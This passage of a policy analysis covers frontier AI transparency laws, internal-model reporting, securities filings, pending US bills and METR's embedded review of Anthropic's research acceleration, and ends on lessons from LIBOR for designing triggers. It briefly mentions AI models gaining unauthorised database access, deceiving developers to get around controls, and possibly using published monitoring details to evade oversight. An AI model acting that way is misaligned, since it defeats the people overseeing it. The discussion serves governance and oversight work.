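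This secrecy also affects how much outsiders can infer from silence. The law makes it nearly certain that a large developer has an assessment. In the earlier example, where a model had a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, silence would raise that chance to only 32 percent if developers would publish one in ten reassuring assessments, but to 81 percent if they would publish nine in ten. Outsiders could therefore learn more from a missing assessment if developers routinely published the reassuring ones, even if the law never required publication.

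California's legislators considered a stronger version of the law. They removed provisions including public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models and a maximum fine of $10 million (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). The final law also lacks a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030, which the committee's earlier analysis describes.

Without audits, the state has little to compare a summary with. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports SB 53 as a way to trust companies' expertise while letting governments verify their statements. But the law is much more developed on trust than on verification. It doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services any power to inspect a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary, whereas the EU's AI Act lets the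 European Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Developers must keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which would help in a lawsuit but would be too late for a policy trigger. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to build its capacity for evaluation.

The definition of a reportable incident leaves further gaps. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI models have gained unauthorised access to external databases. In California, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, if it involves harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, or if the model deceived the developer to get around controls in a way that raised the risk of harm on that scale. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is not reportable by itself if nobody is hurt. The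 official count of incidents could therefore stay at zero even after events that should change a forecast.

New York uses nearly the same definition but has a better deadline. Developers must report within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, even if they haven't formally concluded that it did. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover the incident, and its law doesn't specify how sure they have to be.

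Both states prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. These bans should deter lies and some half-truths, but they would be much harder to use against a company that omits an unflattering figure, particularly one about the speed of research.

California's fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes, by Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2026. If a developer thought it had a 20 percent chance of being caught, its expected fine for one violation would be at most $200,000. The EU limits fines to 3 percent of revenue, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $300 million, which is large enough to affect a decision about disclosure.

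California can also fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. That makes voluntary promises enforceable, but gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version and justify the change, so it could change a threshold before explaining why.

### Reporting on models inside the company

Charnock and colleagues wrote their proposal because neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what developers should disclose about models they use internally. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as use only within the company that built the model. Charnock and colleagues count any model used for important work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems, even if the public can use it too. Their definition is more useful for tracking R&D acceleration, because a developer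 could automate much of its research with a model it also sells.

They divide the disclosures into four categories.

| Category | Example of what to disclose | Main benefit | Main risk | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research, and the share of internal computing that goes to these models | Shows how fast internal progress is | Alerts rivals to a new model and may push them to go faster | Tell regulators first and publish after a short delay |
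| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and how long they work without human steering | Shows how far AI has taken over research | Reveals working methods | Publish a broad summary and give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safety mitigations | How the developer monitors the models and tests its monitoring | Lets experts find weaknesses | Could help attackers, or the models themselves, avoid the monitoring | Keep the details of specific safeguards private |
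| Governance | Who has access, and which uses the company forbids | Shows whether anyone is in a position to stop misuse | A company may avoid looking for problems it would have to publish | Allow confidential reviews |

Developers have already published some of this information without obvious harm. Anthropic has published benchmark results for Mythos Preview and its staff's average estimate of how much more productive the model made them. It also disclosed that it tested the model's safety for 24 hours before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

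Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions to start with: which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it would respond, how internal models' capabilities broadly differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only the second deals directly with the gap between internal and public models, and a developer could answer it as vaguely as "somewhat better at coding".

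A forecaster would gain more from knowing when the developer first used a model internally and how far its score was from that of the best public model. The developer already knows the date and can usually calculate the difference from tests it has run. Scores on the chosen test must still have room to rise. Charnock and colleagues suggest two existing benchmarks but acknowledge that the best models may soon score too high on them for the results to mean much.

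The share of changes that human experts review could also help someone estimate R&D acceleration, but a drop from 90 to 40 percent could mean either that AI is doing more of the work or that the company has become less careful. A regulator would also need to know the number of changes. If that number rose from 1,000 to 5,000 a month while the share fell, experts would be reviewing 2,000 changes a month instead of 900.

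A developer close to a trigger that would burden it has a strong reason to choose favourable figures for these reports. The written record could later expose it, but only if someone eventually learns the truth. Charnock and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in thinking that this risk leaves developers with only weak incentives to mislead. They do recognise that outsiders can't easily confirm a report without access to the models, and they recommend stronger outside oversight.

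### Trade secrets, security and cost

The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* objects that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and burden companies with paperwork. SB 53 already lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why.

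Confidential reports create a different security problem, because a regulator that holds every leading developer's secrets would attract spies. The drafter can reduce this risk by requiring developers to report results, not methods. A thief who learned that a model scored 178 and took 10^27 FLOP to train would know something about the competition but not how to build the model.

Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of reporting, so it is hard to judge. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a developer lists its internal models and sets up a process. For companies with more than $500 million in revenue, a quarterly form with compute totals, dates and test scores should be a minor expense. Repeating long tests for every small update would cost much more, so Charnock and colleagues suggest testing after major updates or every 90 days.

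Confidential reports can still help forecasters if the regulator publishes totals or ranges. In the earlier example, the threshold was 4.5 months of progress above the best public score, and a lag of anywhere from two to six months gave a 38 percent chance that an internal model had already crossed it. If the regulator announced only whether the lag was above or below four months, forecasters could revise that chance to 75 percent if it was above, or to zero if it was below. The announcement would not reveal any model's name, design or exact score.

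Totals protect each developer's figures less when they cover only a few developers. If a regulator published the total compute of two developers, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With five developers, each would learn only the total for the other four. A regulator could also publish wide bands, such as whether the largest run was above or below 10^27 FLOP, and wait a few months before giving more detail.

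### Protecting employees who report

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its own reports. SB 53 protects staff who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on any investigation.

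If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This high standard makes retaliation risky for the company.

However, this protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature removed contractors from it. A researcher outside the safety teams who noticed a misleading summary would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final law has no whistleblower protection of its own.

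Someone is much more likely to report a problem if many people know about it. If each person has an independent 3 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one of 10 people will do so. With 200 people, the number who must be able to read Anthropic's unredacted risk reports, the chance is above 99 percent. Colleagues share the same loyalties and fears, so the true figure for a large group is probably much lower. Still, hiding something from the public would be riskier for a company if many protected employees knew about it.

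Whistleblower protection also depends on what the company has to report. If the law doesn't require a developer to disclose how far ahead its internal models are, an employee who knows about the gap has no violation to report.

### Stock-market filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe its business and main risks in a filing. If the filing is materially false or misleading, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a company raised $10 billion and a misstatement caused its shares to fall by 10 percent, investors could claim about $1 billion, which is a thousand times California's largest fine for one violation.

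Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows what this channel can add. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), Anthropic reported in the filing that code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In early November, the company also warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its R&D threshold, which went further than the public version of its August risk report.

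If the 45-fold rise were a speed-up in research labour, Cotra's formula, with labour and experiments equally important, would give an acceleration of about 3.9. METR estimated about 2, so much of the extra code evidently doesn't speed up research. Companies have a legal reason to mention any serious risk that might come about, since investors are more likely to sue over a missing warning than an unnecessary one. The phrase "may imminently meet" in Anthropic's warning therefore shows that the company took the possibility seriously, but it doesn't give a probability.

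Filings also have gaps. Securities law requires companies to disclose facts that matter to investors, which may not include a test result that would worry a biologist. A private company with no plans to sell shares to the public doesn't file, and Google DeepMind's figures can be hidden in its much larger parent company's totals. Forecasters should still compare every new filing with the developer's latest risk report, because a difference may show what the company thought it had to tell one audience but not the other.

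### Voluntary promises and proposals in Congress

The federal government has mostly relied on developers' promises. Under President Biden, leading developers committed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases". According to Transformer, OpenAI then released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's tests and risks. Google published test information for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, which some people argued was allowed because the commitment set no deadline.

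The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, now has deadlines. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that developers have until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters adds in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies agreed to do this and to form internal safety teams, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. The accord is voluntary, and hiring an auditor doesn't by itself give the public any data.

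Congress is considering three stronger proposals, none of which is law.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests models? | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use or release | Government approval before release | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
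| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it override stronger state laws? | No | No | No |

The last row is a big change from an earlier draft by Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor that states can build on. If the act passed in that form, New York could still demand data that the federal government did not.

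Developers are also trying to influence these rules. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers that bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Lawmakers should hear from companies because they know a lot about what they can practically report. But a company that helps write a definition gains some control over what it must later disclose.

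Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticise its timing. The government could issue emergency orders to stop dangerous models almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the act passed in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. If the best public model kept improving by 14 index points a year, it would gain another 21 points in those 18 months, nearly as much as the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

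The act is also the first of these bills to address the speed of progress directly. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. The center could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

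A limit on growth needs the same inputs as Anthropic's R&D threshold, including a scale, a baseline and a rule about which models count. Suppose the limit is 14 index points a year and regulators measure it on public models. A developer whose internal models improve by 21 points in a year could appear to meet the limit by lengthening the lag between internal use and public release from two months to six, which would hide a third of that progress. Regulators could prevent this by measuring growth from the date staff first use each model. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could supply the scores, since they would test models before internal use.

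## Arranging access for a trusted outside evaluator

An outside evaluator can examine figures that a developer won't publish and that no law requires it to report. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to ongoing access of this kind and called it the key step in verifying any promise to slow AI development. Gyges (2026) quotes that commitment in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with an unqualified no.

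Much of that disagreement is about the terms of access. A developer that admits an evaluator voluntarily can also limit what the evaluator sees and publishes. Both sides should therefore agree on the terms before the work starts, when neither knows whether the findings will be welcome.

### Terms to settle before access begins

| Term | What can go wrong | A reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
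| Data and models | The evaluator tests a public model while staff use a better one | Access to every model in internal use, with test scores, compute and staffing figures |
| Questions | The developer picks questions with reassuring answers | The evaluator chooses, after hearing suggestions |
| Redaction and veto | The developer suppresses an unwelcome finding | Redactions only for reasons listed in advance, and no veto over conclusions |
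| Declaring redactions | Readers mistake a partial account for a full one | The evaluator states what kind of evidence is missing and whether its conclusions depend on it |
| Payment | An evaluator that needs the fee softens its report | Money from elsewhere, and disclosure of anything the developer supplies free |
| Conflicts of interest | Staff assess friends or a future employer | Public declarations, and a waiting period before anyone takes a job there |
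| Ending the arrangement | The developer withdraws access after a critical report | A fixed term, with a public explanation if either side ends it early |

Evaluators disagree about what they should investigate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design, based partly on auditing in other industries, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) would rather have evaluators form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do. She finds companies' current claims too vague to prove or disprove, and notes that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI.

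Cotra's approach is more useful to a forecaster because a developer can't narrow the investigation by claiming less. METR used both approaches at Anthropic. In its review of the August risk report, METR tested the company's statement that it was below a factor of 2, and it separately assessed how fast Anthropic was progressing.

The terms should also cover the evaluator's security, since anyone who holds a developer's secrets becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information was taken, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. The risk is lower if the evaluator works on the developer's computers, but this may let the developer watch what the evaluator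 looks at.

### From a veto to embedded access

The terms of METR's reviews for Anthropic have varied widely. For a pilot review in 2025, METR saw the company's risk report with and without redactions, obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation, and commented publicly on what Anthropic had removed. In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one of the original text and one of Anthropic's revision, so readers could compare them. Its review of the February risk report was narrower. That report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

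A wider exercise in February and March 2026 also included Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning those models write out before answering. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* recounts that METR then wrote a private report for each company, and that the company could approve the non-public evidence for release. The public version states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

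Anthropic had much more control over a review of misalignment risks that METR published on October 20. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it altogether. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

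Even if a developer rarely uses a veto, readers have to allow for reviews they may never see. Suppose that 40 of every 100 reviews are critical and a developer blocks half of those. The public then sees 60 favourable reviews and 20 critical ones, so 75 percent of the published reviews are favourable, compared with 60 percent of all reviews. If evaluators had the right to announce each veto, readers could correct for the missing reviews.

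The three reviewers had agreed to their terms before Anthropic announced better ones on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, but can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that their access nearly matches that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team, and that the company cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

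### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of R&D acceleration at Anthropic took from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR's fuller list, which also includes data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

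METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa describes this as the judgement of most of the METR staff involved.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explanation of the method, puts its coverage at about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic joins these to Epoch AI's public data, but so few results link the two sets that AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ones. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a break date and another to those after it, then calculates

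acceleration = slope after the break / slope before the break

| Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | Around 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A speedup of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. Other analysis choices give values as low as 1.1, which would mean that its progress hardly accelerated.

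METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes all developers. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities, which would mean that 1.9 is too high. Or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do, in which case its own trend would be the better guide to its progress.

A small error in the earlier scores could account for the difference. Suppose the index rose by 1 point a month for the 19 months before October 2025 and by 1.9 points a month for the next 12, for gains of 19 and 22.8 points. If the October 2025 score should have been 3 points higher, the gains become 22 and 19.8 points, and the ratio of the monthly rates drops from 1.9 to about 1.4. An evaluator would therefore want to retest the models from just before October 2025, using the same tests and effort as for the newest models.

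METR's estimate of AI's contribution is much less certain. METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. Progress is now 1.9 times the old rate, so AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic without AI would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. If AI caused only slightly more than half of the acceleration, that figure would be about 1.4.

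*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Ruling out compute still leaves other possible causes, such as better training data or an unusually good run of ideas. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

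### A single jump or a faster trend

Outsiders had been arguing since April about the break in the trend of Anthropic's progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview, asked whether the jump was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Mowshowitz considers "temporary boost" a valid reading for anyone who looks only at public models. Progress could have jumped once, with the Mythos line, and then continued at the old pace.

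Both readings can fit the same total gain. In the example above, Anthropic gained 22.8 points in the year after the break. It could have gained 1.9 points every month, or leapt by 10.8 points at once and gained 1 point a month otherwise. The forecast gain for the following year is 22.8 points under the first reading and 12 under the second. After three months the forecasts differ by only 2.7 points, so a forecaster needs several models from after the leap to tell which is right.

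The unreleased models supplied some of these. Mowshowitz argues that the single-jump explanation no longer works with them on the chart. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic had given the lower figure in the system card for a Haiku model.

An internal-only model described in the August risk report fits the single-jump reading better. It scored just 1.5 AECI points ahead, which Mowshowitz calls about a month of progress. He suspects the index understated the model's abilities because Anthropic had not given it a wide range of general skills. But he sees a big jump from Mythos Preview's 54.8 percent on the test of whether a model could replace the company's research staff. If he is right, the index may understate progress towards automating research when a developer builds models for that purpose alone.

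METR's access changed expert opinion. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The finding is a little more credible because it went against the team's expectations. But Lorica warns that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

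### What Anthropic kept under its control

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them because that evidence could accelerate other developers. METR used its right to declare the redactions and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

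According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued that outside scientists should be able to interpret the evidence themselves, trusting the evaluator only to be honest. She accepted that trade secrets would make this impossible to achieve fully.

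The gap matters most for forecasts. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers who doubt the figure of 1.9 can at least compare it with public scores, but they have no similar way to check whether the acceleration can continue.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute. METR had seen compute figures, so it had some basis for its confidence that compute did not cause the acceleration, but the check would have strengthened that basis. For example, if a company's total compute triples in a year and the share it spends on training rises from 40 to 60 percent, its training compute grows 4.5-fold. An evaluator who knew only the total, and assumed training compute had grown at the same rate, would underestimate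 the new amount by a third. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

British MPs have since asked for the full report. In a letter of December 4, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give it to the House of Commons committee that covers business and science. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, argues that something can be shared in confidence even when there is good reason not to publish it, and asks for a confidential copy by December 11.

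Byrne is right that if the danger is rivals learning from the evidence, a confidential copy protects against it as long as nobody leaks it. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, and MPs would need expert help with evidence that METR's and Anthropic's own researchers disagree about. A secure reading room and a technical adviser would address those problems, and Anthropic could offer both without handing over a copy.

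The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports this and thinks lawmakers should see the full report and everything else the company knows. He would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if there would have been no report without them.

A subpoena would take the decision away from the developer, but it could discourage other developers from admitting evaluators. A company might show METR less if it expected Congress to see every document it shared. Lawmakers could avoid this by demanding the company's own records, which exist whether or not it admits evaluators. Refusing all evaluators would then give a developer no extra protection from a subpoena.

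### Independence and the fear of losing access

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that the company can revoke any power METR has there. METR itself disclosed some of the evidence, saying that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to step aside, but no similar rule binds AI evaluators.

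METR is less exposed financially. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026, so it could survive without any one developer's goodwill. But it could not do this kind of research without access. Suppose an evaluator expects to do ten more investigations at a company, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing them all by 20 percentage points. Publishing it would then mean two fewer investigations on average. The evaluator might persuade itself that gentler wording would do more good in the long run.

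Job prospects create a similar pressure, because developers recruit people with the skills that good evaluators need. Evaluation organizations can limit this by requiring staff to disclose job talks immediately and taking anyone in such talks off the work, but these rules can't stop staff from hoping for an offer later.

A forecaster can partly allow for an evaluator's leniency. For example, there might be a 40 percent chance that a developer has crossed a threshold. A strict evaluator might report 90 percent of real crossings and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of other cases, while a lenient one might report only half of real crossings and raise a false alarm in 2 percent of other cases.

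| Finding | Chance of a crossing, strict evaluator | Chance of a crossing, lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| "Not crossed" | 7% | 25% |
| "Crossed" | 86% | 94% |

A warning from a friendly evaluator deserves a lot of weight, unlike reassurance. METR's finding looks like a warning, which makes it more credible, but it may not have been unwelcome to Anthropic. White's letter cites the accelerating pace of AI as the reason for Amodei's call to slow the industry, and METR's estimate supports that case.

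The evaluator also depends on employees who will speak freely. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

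We can't tell from the public statements whose account is right. A company could enforce a legitimate rule about sensitive data fairly, or use it to punish someone who told an evaluator too much. METR was still able to publish criticism of OpenAI. Thirteen days after the announcement, it published a study in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents.

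Employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on about fifteen interviews, so two or three guarded people could have left a noticeable gap. An access agreement should therefore list the topics that staff may discuss and promise in writing that they won't be penalized for discussing them. It should also let the evaluator choose whom to interview without telling managers who said what.

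### Government institutes and paid auditors

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has nothing like a bank regulator's authority. A government institute could have that authority, and a paid auditor could have some of it if a law attached consequences to the auditor's findings.

| | Non-profit evaluator | Government institute | Paid auditor |
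|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors | Taxpayers | Usually the developer |
| Can it demand data? | No | Only if a law gives it the power | Only what the contract or a law provides |
| Main pressure to be lenient | Losing access | Politics, and good relations with the industry | Losing the client |
| Who hears the results? | The public, after redactions | The government first | The developer first, unless the rules require otherwise |

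The UK's AI Security Institute shows what access a government body can get through good relations with developers. In a written answer on December 3, Chris Elmore said for the Foreign Office that the institute maintains strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continues to test the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Testing before deployment may not cover a model that a company never plans to release. The institute's relationship with Anthropic also didn't get MPs the full METR report, and they had to ask the company for it themselves.

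Public bodies have conflicts of interest too. In a letter of September 4, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of the Commons science committee asked how Matt Clifford could take a senior role at Anthropic and remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. The committee chair also asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between Anthropic and ARIA. The same question applies to an evaluator who has a second job in the industry or used to work in it.

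Paid auditors will soon matter more, because six companies have agreed under the White House accord to hire them by the end of December. Auditing brings professional standards and legal liability that METR's arrangement lacks. But the developer usually chooses the auditor and can replace it. A regulator could collect the fees and assign auditors itself, or require a company to keep the same auditor for, say, three years unless the regulator approved a change.

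Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would allow a government institute and a non-profit to measure the same models separately, and a large difference between their results would reveal an error or a lenient evaluator. METR, a non-profit, already partners with the AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so a public body can combine its legal powers with outside expertise. That help also makes the public body's work a less independent check on METR's.

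### What an evaluator can tell forecasters

Most people will hear only one line of an evaluator's report. AP (2026) said METR had found that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks. The evaluator should therefore decide which line would be most useful for people to hear and make sure the developer can't redact it.

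A yes-or-no answer on whether a developer has crossed a threshold reveals the least, but it can hide how close the answer was, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" did. A range reveals more, but one that includes the threshold, such as 1.5 to 2.8, still doesn't show how likely it is that the developer crossed it.

Giving a probability answers that directly. If the true AECI ratio is as likely to be above 1.9 as below it, and possible values above 1.9 follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, consistent with METR's upper limit of 2.8, there is about a 40 percent chance that the ratio exceeds 2. The best single guess would have been "no," and a forecaster who took it literally would have lowered their estimate from 40 percent to zero. An evaluator who knows the redacted evidence can give a better estimate than this calculation, because the published interval leaves that evidence out.

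Giving a probability also lets others test the evaluator's accuracy. If the truth comes out later, forecasters can check whether thresholds the evaluator gave a 40 percent chance of being crossed were crossed about 40 percent of the time. This check would take a long time with a handful of developers and a few reports a year, so evaluators should give probabilities for several questions in each report.

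The evaluator's questions need care because answers that are harmless individually can together reveal a confidential figure. If a figure lies between 1 and 5, four yes-or-no answers can narrow it to a range 0.25 wide. The evaluator and the developer should agree on a fixed set of thresholds in advance and report on the same ones every time. For R&D acceleration, a rival who learned even the exact figure would know how fast the company was moving but very little about how it was doing so. The rival might still respond by speeding up, which is a reason to delay the report briefly or round the figure.

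Some evidence should reach rival developers. Cotra says that AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. A full account of how one developer monitors its models could help others monitor theirs. An agreement could make evidence about safety practices public by default, except for details that would help someone evade the safeguards, and allow redaction of training methods, which could help rivals catch up.

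For the rest, the evaluator could preserve the evidence until it is less sensitive. When it releases the public version, it could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents. If the developer released the full report two years later, anyone could confirm that it was the original and judge whether the evaluator had read the evidence fairly.

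## Writing the trigger so that withholding data does not pay

LIBOR, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, was the main benchmark for short-term interest rates around the world, and at least $350 trillion of derivatives and other financial products depended on it. The banks that supplied its figures had a large financial interest in it. An AI trigger that depends on developers' figures has the same weakness, so its drafter can learn from how banks moved LIBOR and from what replaced it.

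### LIBOR and SOFR

Every working day, a panel of large banks estimated the interest rate at which they could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. A bank could give an estimate without having borrowed anything. For the dollar rate, 18 banks gave estimates, and the organisers discarded the four highest and four lowest and averaged the rest.

One bank could still move the average even though the extreme answers were thrown out. Suppose the 18 answers run from 5.31 to 5.48 percent in steps of 0.01, so the middle ten average 5.395. If the bank that would have answered 5.44 answers 5.30 instead, the organisers discard its answer, but another bank's 5.34 moves into the middle ten and the average falls to 5.385. In messages, one Barclays trader put the gain from each hundredth of a percentage point at "about a couple of million dollars".

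In September 2006, a Barclays trader with a big position asked the colleague who submitted the bank's figures to help keep the three-month rate at 5.39% for a few days. During the 2008 financial crisis, banks had another reason to submit low figures, because high ones would have suggested that lenders thought them risky.

In 2012, regulators fined Barclays £290 million, and the British government accepted reforms to LIBOR. Banks had to base their answers on real transactions and keep records, the organisers were to publish each bank's answers after a three-month delay, and knowingly misleading a benchmark became a crime. But banks were by then making few unsecured loans to one another, so they had few transactions to use. The last LIBOR rates came out in June 2023.

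Courts have since overturned all ten American convictions over LIBOR and eight of the nine English ones. In 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled that a judge was wrong to tell jurors that a submitter's answer could not be genuine if it took any account of the bank's commercial interests. It is hard to prove that someone lied about the rate at which a bank *could* have borrowed. A drafter should therefore ask developers for facts that can be checked against records, such as the date staff first used a model.

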